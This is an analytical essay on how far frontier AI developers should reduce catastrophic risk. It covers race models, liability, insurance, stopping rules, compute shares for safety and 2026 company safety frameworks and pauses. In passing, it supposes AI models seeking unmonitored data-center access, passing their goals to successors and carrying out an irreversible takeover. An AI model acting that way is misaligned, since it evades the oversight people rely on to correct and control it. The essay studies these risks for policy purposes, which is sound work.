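Even a developer that could measure its risk exactly might stop reducing it far too early, because a catastrophe would harm other people much more than it would harm the developer. On the curve where risk starts at 1% and each $1 billion halves it, society should stop spending near $14.5 billion. A company that counts only its own value of $1 trillion would stop after $2.8 billion, when the risk is about 0.14%, or 3,300 times the level at which society should stop. Another $1 billion would remove 0.07 percentage points of risk. That reduction is worth $2.4 trillion to Americans in total but only about $720 million to the company, so the company would not spend the money.

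The catastrophe would also kill the company's staff. Valuing 10,000 employees at $10 million each raises the company's loss by $100 billion, but on this curve that justifies only about $140 million of extra spending.

Companies have commercial reasons to make their products safe. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) predicts that fierce competition will bring considerable investment against many types of accident, and notes that safety is hard to separate from product quality. Companies give catastrophic risks less attention, and the paper cites reports of leading firms rushing their tests for dangerous capabilities. A donor who wants to reduce the last part of the risk should be wary of funding work that also improves the product, because the company would probably have done that work anyway and can spend what it saves on building stronger models.

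### Liability and insurance

If courts made the company pay for all the harm it caused, its loss would equal society's and it would choose the same stopping point. This works for harms that the company can afford. A company worth $1 trillion can pay for $100 billion of damage. If it causes $3.3 quadrillion of damage, it can still pay only $1 trillion, which it would have lost in the catastrophe anyway. The threat of a lawsuit therefore gives it no extra reason to reduce the risk, and if the catastrophe killed everyone, there would be no courts to hear the case.

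Insurance helps because the company pays before anything goes wrong, and pays less if it becomes safer. But insurers depend on most customers not claiming at once, and a catastrophe would bring every claim together. No insurer could pay $3.3 quadrillion. An insurer that would go bankrupt in a catastrophe has no more reason to charge for the full loss than the company had to prevent it, so the premium would reflect only the losses the insurer could cover.

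The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed that courts award extra damages for smaller accidents that could have been much worse. This would give companies a reason to care about catastrophes while they can still pay. But if there were 100 serious incidents for every catastrophe, the damages for each incident would have to be $33 trillion to cover the whole loss. At an affordable $10 billion each, covering it would take 330,000 incidents per catastrophe.

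A government could instead charge the company a fee equal to the expected loss. At a risk of 0.1%, the fee would be $3.3 trillion, more than the company is worth, but the company could reduce the risk, and so the fee, by spending on safety. On the halving curve, it would spend $14.5 billion on safety and then owe about $1.4 billion. On the slower curve, it would spend $181 billion and owe about the same amount, a total that a company worth $1 trillion could just about survive.

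The fee is the only remedy here that leads the company to society's stopping point, but it requires someone to measure the risk. A change of 0.01 percentage points in the estimate would change the bill by $330 billion, so the company might find it cheaper to dispute the estimate than to reduce the risk.

### One careful developer and one careless one

Suppose one developer carries a 1% risk of catastrophe and another carries 20%, and the risks are independent. The chance that humanity survives both is 79.2%. Cutting the first developer's risk to 0.1% raises that chance by 0.72 percentage points, while cutting the second's to 19% raises it by 0.99 points.

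The two cuts differ much more in effort than in results. If each unit of effort halves a developer's risk, the first cut takes 3.3 units and the second takes less than a tenth of a unit. A careful developer may therefore do more good by sharing its safety methods than by perfecting its own system. The classifiers that Cunningham and colleagues described may be an example, since they cost little to run and another company could build its own version.

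Sharing a safety technique helps only if the other developer uses it. Its 20% may come from hasty releases, which no shared technique would prevent, or it may respond to the added safety by releasing more. If both developers rely on the same method, a flaw in it could make both their protections fail.

Removing the last fraction of the careful developer's risk also becomes more valuable as other risks fall. Suppose the developer makes a one-time cut of 0.05 percentage points, as in the opening example. If the rest of the industry imposes a 20% risk every year for ten years, humanity has an 11% chance of surviving that risk, so the cut adds 0.005 points to the chance of surviving the decade. If the others impose 0.1% a year, the cut adds almost the full 0.05 points, about nine times as much. People who think the industry is reckless should therefore put less value on making its safest developer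 even safer, and more on changing the others.

A delay by the careful developer can also send customers to the careless one. When the careless developer's risk is 20%, the extra month in the opening example raises joint survival by 0.04 percentage points. If the delay increases the careless developer's risk to 20.05%, that gain disappears.

### How rivals respond

The two-developer calculation holds the other developer's behavior fixed, while race models let it vary. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman imagine teams that each choose a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner then causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. To each team, winning safely is worth 1, a disaster 0, and a rival's safe win 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between them. *Safe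 Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which borrows the idea, suggests that firms may prefer a rival's win to a disaster if being first brings only a modest advantage, or if a disaster would damage an economy they all depend on.

Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses *s*, the follower can win only by choosing a safety level below *s* − Δ, so winning is worth at most *s* − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The follower will undercut the leader whenever the first amount is larger, which happens when *s* is above Δ/*e*. The leader can therefore afford a safety level of

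s = Δ/e,

up to the maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.1 and an enmity of 1, meaning that each team considers a rival's win as bad as a disaster, the leader's safety level is 0.1 and the risk is 90%. If the enmity is 0.2, the risk is 50%. At 0.1 or below, the leader can be completely safe.

More competitors usually increase the risk. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks. When the same resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed. Beyond a critical number of firms, each one keeps racing even though it expects AGI to do it more harm than good. In an account from her university's policy school (UChicago Harris, 2026), Dziuda explained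 that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

Competition can also slow firms down. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) show in *AI Safety and Competition* that a firm may delay its release to learn from a rival's experience, although it may release too early if being first is valuable enough.

It is less certain whether one developer's restraint spreads to the others. According to UChicago Harris, a firm that can convincingly commit to caution should lead its competitors to slow down as well. Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) finds a weaker response. In its baseline, three labs each put half their computing power into research on stronger models, and the probability of catastrophe is 75%. If all three cut that share to 0.06%, the probability falls to 6%. If only one does, its rivals cut theirs to 35% and the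 probability falls to 57%, so the lone lab achieves 27% of the reduction that a common rule would. In the baseline, rivals do not respond to small acts of restraint, and if the prize for winning were smaller, they would speed up.

Gan also calculates how much a month's delay has to reduce the hazard before labs will accept it. For racing labs the hurdle is

Nr + κ(N − 1)π,

where N is the number of labs, r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much a month's lead improves a lab's odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the industry's final value. With three labs, r at 0.25%, κ at 0.075 and π at a half, the hurdle is about 8.3% a month. Under a common rule that maximizes the labs' joint profits, the hurdle is only r. The last column of the table applies each hurdle to a month's delay that would halve the whole industry's risk.

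| Who decides | Cut in hazard needed to justify a month | Halving is worth a month if the risk is above |
|---|---|---|
| A common rule for all labs | 0.25 points | 0.5% |
| Separate labs, with no prize for speed | 0.75 points | 1.5% |
| Racing labs | 8.3 points | about 15% |

The month in the opening example removes 0.05 points, too little to justify it even under the common rule. So ending the race would not by itself persuade companies to work on the last part of the risk, because the common rule in this model still counts only the labs' losses. The racing figure is also more an assumption than a finding, since Gan assumed that racing labs spend half their computing power on research and chose κ to fit. If racing at full speed carries a 25% risk instead of 75%, the racing hurdle falls to 1.7 points, and labs would give up a month to halve any risk above about 3%.

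Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, also find that low risk encourages racing. Their two firms can change speed at any time, while safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate. At a low hazard, racing is the only stable pattern of the kind they study. At an intermediate hazard, racing and keeping pace with safety are both stable, and at a high hazard only keeping pace is. Suppose racing makes both firms' profits grow by 4% a year, and safety advances at half the firms' top speed. Keeping pace lowers that growth by 2 percentage points, so it benefits the firms only if racing carries a hazard above 2% a year. At 0.1% a year, two firms that care only about profit have no common interest in slowing down.

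Safety work may even encourage firms to go further. In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), the danger comes from developing the technology, and each firm can stop for good. Rivals stop, at the latest, when another step would raise a firm's profits by a smaller percentage than the risk it adds. If safety work halves the hazard at every level of technology, this limit moves further out. With the values from one of the paper's examples, the total probability of disaster then rises from 78% to 83% if both firms go to the limit, because they spend longer in the dangerous range. In Gan's model, labs offset only 26% to 34% of the gain from more productive safety research. They can go faster but not further, because the danger ends at a fixed level of capability.

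The models also lead to different conclusions about openness. Armstrong and his coauthors found that the more teams know about each other's capabilities, the greater the danger. In their model, teams choose a safety level once and cannot react to each other. When firms can respond to seeing a rival stop, as in *Racing to Ruin*, fast and reliable information usually makes it easier to stop together. A developer can't stop safely if its rival will race on for months before noticing. But at intermediate levels of trust, somewhat faster detection can make things worse, because each firm is tempted to wait for the other to stop first.

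### A hurried developer and a pressured one

Shlegeris of Redwood Research describes two reasons why a developer might limit what it gives up for safety. One is that the developer shares the values and beliefs of the person urging it to be safer but has to hurry, perhaps because a competitor is a year behind and it thinks it would be disastrous if that competitor caught up. According to Redwood Research, such a developer trades safety for usefulness efficiently, choosing the measures that remove the most risk for the usefulness they sacrifice. Better techniques and a larger safety budget both help it.

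Reducing the last part of its own risk can be a bad use of this developer's time. Suppose only the first system to arrive matters, and the developer's system carries a 0.1% risk while the competitor's would carry 20%. Spending a month to halve the developer's risk is worth it only if the delay raises the competitor's chance of arriving first by less than about 0.25 percentage points. If the developer's risk were 10%, a month that halved it would be worth it even if the competitor's chance of arriving first rose from zero to 33%.

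This argument's weakness is that every developer can use it. If two equally careful developers each believe the other is reckless, both will skip the month. A developer that relies on this argument needs better evidence about its competitor's 20% than a general impression that competitors are careless.

In Shlegeris's other case, the developer cares less about the risk, but people who care more have some influence over the developer. The trade can still be efficient. For example, employees who could threaten to quit might get the company to accept changes up to some total cost and let them choose which ones. They know enough about the company to choose well and to check that it makes the changes.

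The efficiency disappears if the pressure comes from people with different beliefs about what is dangerous. Suppose a company will accept four weeks of delay. It could use them for two two-week reviews of its training environment, which together would remove one percentage point of risk, or for a prominent public consultation, which would remove almost none. Informed employees would ask for the reviews. A company that mainly wants to calm its critics might choose the consultation, and if the critics won another four weeks, it might hold a second one.

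Shlegeris therefore suggests judging some measures by how easily outsiders could get a company to adopt them, not only by how much risk they remove for the effort they take. He favors AI control partly because outsiders can check it even if the company isn't very sincere about it. Outside pressure probably works worst on the last part of the risk, because it is hard to show anyone a failure that has never happened.

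### Matching the competition

Some companies have written the comparison with rivals into their policies. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, examined the 13 organizations that had published safety frameworks by October 2025. At least six of them referred to judging their own risk against competitors' models: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. If a competitor releases a similar model with weaker safeguards, a company with such a policy may decide to weaken its own. (Anthropic has since rewritten its policy.)

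The reasoning is strongest for misuse. A terrorist refused by one model can try another, so the least protected model largely determines the risk, and a better filter on the best-protected one may achieve very little. Google DeepMind similarly wrote that some safeguards lose much of their value to society unless every relevant company adopts them. Before making the change, OpenAI would have to rigorously confirm the competitor's weakness and judge that the overall risk would not rise meaningfully. It would also announce the change and keep its own safeguards stronger than the competitor's.

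But a company usually can't see enough of a competitor's system to make that judgment. Williams and colleagues point out that companies struggle to assess even their own models and safeguards, and that some of a competitor's protections may be secret. An attacker also may not know which model is weakest, may find it hard to switch, or may get more help from two models together than from either alone.

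The argument mostly fails for accidents and loss of control. A badly behaved model harms more people if more people use it, and two models that each have a 1% chance of escaping human control create a total risk of roughly 2%. These risks add up as in the two-developer example, so a competitor's carelessness barely reduces the value of a developer's own precautions.

Even accurate judgments can erode safety if companies make them one after another. Suppose six companies take turns weakening their safeguards, each time raising the industry's total risk by 10%, which each company regards as small. After one round the total is 77% higher, and after four rounds it is almost ten times its original level. Williams and colleagues call this the "boiling frog" problem. Safety could also decline suddenly if one company abandons its safeguards and the rest follow.

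The comparison is unusual outside AI. European transport regulators have a rule that a new system must be at least as safe overall as existing ones, but Williams and colleagues doubt that an airline could persuade a regulator to relax its precautions because a competitor had killed more passengers. The policy could also expose a company to lawsuits, because adopting a safeguard and later dropping it shows that the company knew about the risk. In some jurisdictions, several asbestos companies can each be liable for a worker's illness, even though the worker would still have become ill if only one of them had taken precautions.

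### Improving the future instead

Some of the effort spent on preventing catastrophe might do more good if it went to improving the future humanity will have if it survives. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, in the essay series *Better Futures* (2025), argue that people concerned with the long term should pay more attention to how good that future will be. The expected value of the future can be written as the chance of survival multiplied by the value of a surviving future, measured as a share of the best that humanity could achieve. If the chance is 80% and the share is 10%, the expected value is 8% of the best. Guaranteeing survival would raise it to 10%, while making a surviving future as good as possible would raise it to 80%.

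The argument gets stronger as the risk falls. The developer's month raises the chance of survival from 99.9% to 99.95%. If a surviving future would achieve 10% of what it could, raising that to 10.005% would do as much good. Someone might do this by making it slightly less likely that a small group uses AI to seize power and entrench its values permanently.

One reply is that the 10% depends on a demanding view of what a good future is. Someone who thinks a free and prosperous civilization would achieve 90% of the best possible value would reach the opposite conclusion. If the chance of survival is 80%, guaranteeing survival would add 18 percentage points of expected value, while perfecting the future would add only 8.

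We also can't infer from the size of a problem how much the next unit of effort will achieve. Extinction is permanent, so preventing it has a lasting effect, but an improvement in laws or values might disappear within a generation. MacAskill and Moorhouse can answer that advanced AI may make some early choices permanent, so improving those choices could have a lasting effect too. But nobody has measured whether any project raises the value of the future by a twentieth of a percent, and people would disagree about whether some of the changes were improvements. The argument is a good reason to look for such projects, but a developer would need to find one before comparing it with another month of safety work.

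## Rules for deciding that the risk is low enough

A developer that has decided to keep reducing the risk from its own system still needs a rule for when to stop. Courts, regulators and AI researchers have suggested four main kinds. Under a fixed threshold, the developer works until the risk falls below a set level. Under the British standard "as low as reasonably practicable", it works until the next reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. A ceiling on hazard limits the risk in each month or year, for as long as the danger lasts. A minimum share of resources commits the developer to spending, for example, at least a quarter of its compute on safety, whatever the level of risk.

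The table applies these rules to the two curves from the spending example, where the risk starts at 1%, the loss is $3.3 quadrillion and the first $1 billion halves the risk. "Grossly more" here means ten times, and a budget of $20 billion represents a share of resources. The table has no row for a ceiling because it works like a threshold within each period.

| Rule | Spending if each billion halves the risk | Risk left, per million | Spending if risk falls as 1/(1 + x) | Risk left, per million |
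|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 1 in 10,000 | $6.6 billion | 100 | $99 billion | 100 |
| Threshold of 1 in a million | $13.3 billion | 1 | $10 trillion | 1 |
| Stop when costs equal benefits | $14.5 billion | 0.44 | $181 billion | 55 |
| Stop when costs are ten times benefits | $17.8 billion | 0.044 | $573 billion | 17 |
| Fixed budget | $20 billion | 0.0095 | $20 billion | 476 |

With a threshold, the developer knows its final risk but not the cost. Reaching one in a million takes $13.3 billion on one curve and $10 trillion on the other. With a fixed budget, it knows the cost, but the final risk differs by a factor of 50,000 between the curves. Under the British standard both vary, the spending about 32-fold and the risk about 400-fold. Since nobody knows which curve a frontier developer is on, choosing a rule partly means choosing whether the cost or the risk will be uncertain.

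### A fixed threshold

Thresholds are the most familiar of these rules in AI. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* describes companies choosing risk thresholds in advance, committing to specific safeguards at each one, and preparing to pause if the safeguards are not ready. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists conditions for halting development among the features company policies share. Choosing thresholds early matters because a developer with a finished model and a launch date has a strong incentive to conclude that the model is safe enough.

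Once the risk is below the threshold, the developer has no further duty. If the threshold were 0.1%, the developer in the opening example could release its model at once, even though another month of work would be worth $1.65 trillion to Americans. If the threshold were 0.05%, it would have to do that work before release, even if the same reduction took ten years instead of a month.

In *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025) object to companies setting these limits alone. They point out that food and drug manufacturers are not the sole judges of their products' safety, and they want governments, academics and civil society to help choose the thresholds. They also recommend a safety margin to allow for uncertainty.

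The margin can take a lot of effort to achieve. A developer whose risk estimates may be ten times too low has to aim for 0.01% to be confident of staying under 0.1%. On the exponential curve, where each unit of effort halves the risk, this takes 3.3 more units. On the power-law curve, starting from 10%, it raises the total effort from 99 units to 999.

Most companies avoid part of this difficulty by setting thresholds for what a model can do, such as helping a novice make a known biological weapon. They can test for such abilities more easily than they can estimate the probability of a catastrophe. But crossing a threshold shows only that a model needs more safeguards, and someone still has to decide when the safeguards are good enough.

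### As low as reasonably practicable

The British standard goes back to a case in which a section of roadway in a coal mine gave way and killed a miner named Edwards. The law required the mine's owner to keep its roadways secure unless it could show that this was not reasonably practicable, and the owner argued that shoring up every roadway in every mine would be too expensive.

In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), the Court of Appeal found for the miner's widow. The mine owner had to secure the roadways that needed it, though not every roadway. Lord Justice Asquith explained that "reasonably practicable" is narrower than "physically possible". Before any accident, the owner must weigh the risk against the sacrifice, in money, time or trouble, needed to prevent it. The owner escapes liability only by showing a "gross disproportion" between the two, with the risk insignificant beside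 the sacrifice.

A safety measure that costs slightly more than it is worth is therefore still compulsory. If g is the number of dollars a company must be willing to spend to prevent one dollar of expected harm, the stopping rule becomes

−R′(x) L = 1/g.

This has the same effect as multiplying the loss by g. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which enforces the standard, has never fixed a value for g. In evidence to an inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station in the 1980s, it suggested a factor of up to three for workers. For the public, it suggested a factor of about two when the risk is low and ten when it is high. Because the factor for the public shrinks as the risk falls, it gives the last part of the risk less extra weight than the first.

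The burden of proof may matter more than the factor. Nobody has measured how much catastrophic risk another month of work removes, so a developer would struggle to prove that the month's cost was grossly out of proportion to its benefit. This uncertainty favors neither side in an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, but under *Edwards* it counts against the developer. At a factor of three, the month in the opening example would have to cost about $5 trillion before the developer could skip it.

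The standard would even change the answer for Bostrom's superintelligence. At the actual death rate, about 5.2 million people would die during a month's wait, which would save 4 million lives on average. A loss 30% larger than the benefit is not grossly disproportionate, so the developer would have to wait. This is strange. Courts gave extra weight to safety because an employer was weighing its own money against other people's lives, and there is much less reason to do so when lives would be lost either way.

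HSE inspectors usually check whether a company follows recognized good practice, and ask for the full calculation only in unusual cases. An inspector using this approach might well have objected to OpenAI's reliance on a single sandbox in July. But the approach depends on settled practices, and frontier AI has few that are certain to still work on the next model.

### A limit for each person and a limit for everyone

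HSE combines the standard with two thresholds. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), it put the limit of tolerable risk at about a 1 in 1,000 chance of death per year for workers and 1 in 10,000 for members of the public. Above the limit, an activity must normally stop or become safer, whatever its benefits. Below about 1 in a million per year, HSE regards the risk as broadly acceptable and does not usually press for further reductions. Between these thresholds, the company must reduce the risk as far as reasonably practicable.

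If the developer in the opening example released one such model a year, its 0.1% risk would equal the limit for workers and be ten times the limit for the public. After the extra month of work, the risk would still be five times the public limit. Under these bands, the developer could not release the model in either case and would have to keep working long after the extra month, which already seemed hard to justify.

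But HSE wrote the bands for the risk to one person from one activity. Suppose a chemical plant exposes each of its 1,000 neighbors to a 1 in 10,000 risk of death each year. On average, it would kill one of them every ten years. If a frontier model exposed all 8 billion people to the same risk, it would kill an average of 800,000 a year. Even at 1 in a million, it would kill 8,000. The limit for an individual seems reasonable partly because few people live near a plant that reaches it.

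People can also move away from a plant, and most live near only one, but everyone is exposed to every frontier developer. If six developers each stayed just inside the public limit, the combined risk would be nearly six times that limit. The average number of deaths per year also doesn't show that everyone would die in the same year, leaving no one to compensate the families or change the rules.

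HSE has a separate guideline for accidents that kill many people at once. For a single major industrial site, it considers the risk intolerable if an accident killing 50 or more people is likelier than 1 in 5,000 a year. If we lower the permitted probability in proportion to the number of deaths, an accident that kills 8 billion people would have to be rarer than about 1 in 800 billion a year. HSE never intended the guideline to apply to accidents that large, and no developer could demonstrate such a low risk. But one regulator's published figures can support a limit of 1 in 10,000 a year or one 80 million times stricter, so a demand that AI be as safe as other industries doesn't set a clear limit until someone chooses between them.

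### A ceiling on hazard

Forecasters have proposed a limit for AI that is far looser than either figure. *How to pace the US frontier*, from the AI Futures Project, suggests that the US government could eventually require each frontier company to keep its existential risk below 1% per month. Several outside organizations, with the same access as employees, would estimate the risk from each company's operations over a coming period. The regulator would then average their estimates, using the same weights for every company.

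A risk of 1% a month compounds to about 11% a year. That is more than 100 times HSE's limit for workers and more than 1,000 times its limit for the public. Three companies at this threshold would together impose a risk of about 30% a year. AI Futures Project calls the threshold "enormously high" in one sense and compares it with the US aviation limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Per hour, a risk of 1% a month is about 14,000 times the aviation limit, and the outcome would be much worse than a plane crash.

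The group chose the number by asking what the United States could achieve alone. In its example, the scenario that Gan borrowed, 18 months of development at full speed carry a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover. The group thinks regulation might lower that chance to about 40% while keeping the country ahead of China. Three companies at 1% a month each would reach 40% after about 17 months, so the figures are consistent if regulation hardly lengthens the period. If regulation extended the period to 30 months, the same ceiling would permit a total risk of about 60%.

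The other reason for such a high ceiling is that a lower one might be impossible to meet while AI is improving so quickly. To stay under even 1%, a company might need plans for what to do if a training run produces a more capable model than expected, or if a model tries to get unmonitored access to a data center. It would also have to convince the assessors that it would follow them. In Gan's model of a similar ceiling, the necessary safety research took 17.2 months with all of a developer's compute.

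These are reasons to think the ceiling is ambitious, but they don't show that the risk it allows is acceptable. The group says it could adjust the target as evidence comes in, for example if China adopted similar rules. Adjusting it would be very important, because the ceiling can't stay at the same level indefinitely. If three companies each ran a 1% risk a month, a catastrophe would become more likely than not within two years. A government that used such a ceiling would need to set an end date or limit the total risk.

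A ceiling also gives a developer no reason to reduce its risk further once it is below the limit. If the ceiling were 1% a month, a company at 0.1% could take on more risk to go faster. AI Futures Project regards some of this flexibility as an advantage. Companies would slow down only where that lowered the risk, and they might agree to use safer algorithms that are ten times less efficient. If a company caught a model trying to pass its own goals to its successor, the ceiling would encourage the company to withdraw that model, which would help more than a general slowdown.

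The group acknowledges that assessors might lack competence or give in to pressure from companies, and that a hostile government could use their judgments to punish a company it disliked. It also acknowledges that companies might neglect research that is useful only in the long run. The rule would require numerical estimates of risk, and the group notes that METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, one of the closest existing examples, contains none.

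Assessors do not yet have the access they need either. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the program OpenAI announced in November gives staff from four organizations much narrower access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that such programs have no standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. An assessor with this access could check particular claims, but could hardly tell a 1% monthly risk from a 3% one.

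### A minimum share of resources

Requiring developers to spend a set share of their resources on reducing risk is attractive because a regulator can count computer chips even when it cannot measure risk. Developers and researchers have proposed several such shares.

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team to work on how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It promised the team 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by then, over four years. Within a year, both of the team's leaders had left and OpenAI had dissolved the team. One of the leaders, Jan Leike, wrote that the team had sometimes struggled for compute. Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team never came close to receiving the promised amount, and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips.

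Even a developer that kept such a promise might soon be spending only a small share of its compute. If its total compute doubled every six months, as Gan assumes, 20% of the 2023 amount would be 5% of the total after one year and just over 1% after two.

Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), called on large technology companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research budgets to safety and ethical use, an amount they wanted to be comparable to spending on AI's capabilities. They estimated that only 1% to 3% of AI publications were about safety, which is good evidence that the field was small. But they did not base the one-third figure on an estimate of how much risk the money would remove.

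AI Futures Project suggests that companies use at least 25% of all their compute for safety research and at least 70% to serve outside customers. This would leave at most 5% for making models more capable. The 25% can't be compared directly with a third because the two figures are shares of different totals. Of the 30% not reserved for customers, safety would receive at least five-sixths.

Companies could easily label other research as safety work, so the group would require them to publish the results and most of the code. A company that passed off capability research as safety work would then be paying for research it had to share with its competitors. But companies would keep their best code out of experiments they had to publish, which could make the safety research less relevant to their real models. The group would therefore start at about 5%, adjust the publication rules, and raise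 the share only once the research was producing more safety than capability.

A fixed share of compute for safety has no stopping point. A developer with a 0.1% risk would have to keep spending a quarter of its compute on safety, and one with a 20% risk could stop at a quarter. Either would have to keep spending that share even if further work barely reduced the risk. AI Futures Project prefers a well-run ceiling because a constant share gains most of its extra time early, when models are less capable. Extra time is most valuable later, when the danger is greatest and AI can help more with safety research.

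*How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) suggests that policymakers specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks, and how much of it is too much. Past that threshold, they would encourage companies to move compute and staff into safety, protecting society, or spreading the benefits of existing AI. This would avoid a permanent burden on companies whose research is harmless. But policymakers would still have to decide where to set the threshold, and Fist and colleagues warn that any slowdown could also delay benefits such as new cures.

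### What developers disclose

Anthropic has published one of the few figures for the share of research computing power that a developer actually devotes to safety. Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models* that about 6% of the computing power the company used for AI research went to safety in a sample week in July 2026. Anthropic called the figure conservative because the company classed work as capability work if it advanced safety and capability equally.

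News reports disagree about what a second figure, 12%, measures. According to Soni, it is safety's share of the compute used for research that AI carries out. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) describes it as the share of all research compute that went to AI-driven research for any purpose. The 6% figure is safer to use. It is less than a fifth of the share Bengio and colleagues asked for, but theirs was a share of budgets, which include salaries as well as compute.

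Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes compute allocation as one of three measures to help outsiders follow AI development. If labs published their allocation regularly, it would be much harder for them to break a promise like OpenAI's unnoticed. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta do not appear to publish comparable figures.

In the draft prospectus for its planned public share sale, Anthropic did not disclose how much it had spent on safety research, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. The company did warn investors that the returns on this spending were unclear, and that safety research competes with model development for compute, money and skilled researchers.

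Anthropic's IPO filing allows a rough upper limit on its spending on computing for safety research. *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (The Indian Express, 2026) reports that the company spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. If all of this had gone to AI research, and the July week was typical, safety's 6% share would be about $540 million. The true figure for computing is lower, because much of it served customers, but the estimate excludes safety researchers' salaries.

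Compute, skilled people and time probably limit this work more than money does. Zvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* reports that Anthropic had $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments at the end of June. Together that is about nine times the $14.5 billion at which, on the halving curve, society should stop spending. A rule expressed in dollars would therefore constrain such a company less than one expressed in compute.

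### The rules in force

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) comes closest to a legal rule about residual risk. The code is voluntary, but a developer that signs it can use it to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025, while Meta declined. Signatories promise to continue developing, selling or using a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. They define their own tiers of risk, mainly by what a model can do, and must allow a margin of safety. The code is a fixed threshold, but it sets no maximum probability, so each developer chooses the level. It does not require a developer to keep reducing the risk once it is acceptable.

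OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* responds to the code and to a similar Californian law. OpenAI will not deploy a model whose residual risk exceeds acceptable levels unless further safeguards reduce that risk enough. It considers the size and probability of the harm, and records why it finds the risk acceptable and what might make that judgment wrong. If OpenAI cannot rule out that a model has crossed a capability threshold, it may treat the model as if it has. The framework's sections on accepting risk give no probability.

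OpenAI could borrow a numerical limit for part of the range. It counts an incident as severe if a model contributes materially to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage, and HSE's limit for an accident of about that size is 1 in 5,000 a year. A number would let outsiders argue about the evidence instead of the word "acceptable". Finding a number for loss of control, the category closest to catastrophe as defined here, would be harder. OpenAI describes its tiers for that risk as exploratory, except for those on AI improving itself.

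*Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which summarizes an older OpenAI policy, describes two levels of capability. A model with "High" capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must "sufficiently minimize" the risk before releasing the model. A model with "Critical" capability could open up new routes, and needs safeguards during development as well. The phrase "sufficiently minimize" combines two different rules. Minimizing a risk means reducing it as far as possible, while reducing it sufficiently means stopping at some level, which the summary does not quantify.

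The decision then depends on who makes it. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of company leaders recommends safeguards, senior management accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the result. All of them work for or govern a company that would bear only a small part of the loss from a catastrophe. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that OpenAI began rewriting the policy in August 2026, as its models approached or crossed thresholds that largely date from 2023.

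Anthropic has moved away from a fixed threshold. Earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause if it could not implement adequate safeguards. Version 3, which took effect in February 2026, dropped this commitment and relies more on published risk reports and plans for future safety work. Semafor reported at the time that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

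Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, said the change abandons any promise by Anthropic to slow down or stop on its own when it cannot show that the risk is low. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the change as necessary for flexibility, according to thezvi's summary of the exchange. His case is reasonable if a pause would merely hand the lead to a less careful company. But the change means that Anthropic can judge a risk too high and still proceed, which neither a fixed threshold nor a ceiling on hazard would allow. Thezvi reads the prospectus in the same way, as saying that Anthropic will admit outside evaluators on its own but wants any wider slowdown to apply to the whole industry.

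### When developers have stopped

Companies have nevertheless stopped or delayed work several times in 2026. In his reply to Calvin, which thezvi reprints, Amodei says that Anthropic had its Mythos models in February but did not release them generally until June, when it had stronger safeguards against hacking. Until then, only selected partners could use them, to improve their defenses. Amodei thinks Anthropic probably lost much of a several-month lead by waiting. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic also disclosed in the public prospectus that it delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns.

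OpenAI's first pause came after the attack on Hugging Face and the discovery that its coming model, Astra, might have reached the Critical level for hacking. The Free Press Journal reports that in August the company said it had paused one kind of training for two weeks and was holding back its largest planned run. Much of the work on Astra also had to meet a stricter security standard before it could proceed. Amelia Glaese, a vice president at OpenAI, said in Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* that researchers would have to wait "as long as it takes" to meet the requirements.

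That wording describes a fixed threshold, because the duty applies however long the delay lasts. But the threshold was a list of safeguards that OpenAI wrote, not a level of risk. If the delay became too expensive, the company could change the list, and outsiders would find it hard to tell whether it had done so because of better evidence or impatience.

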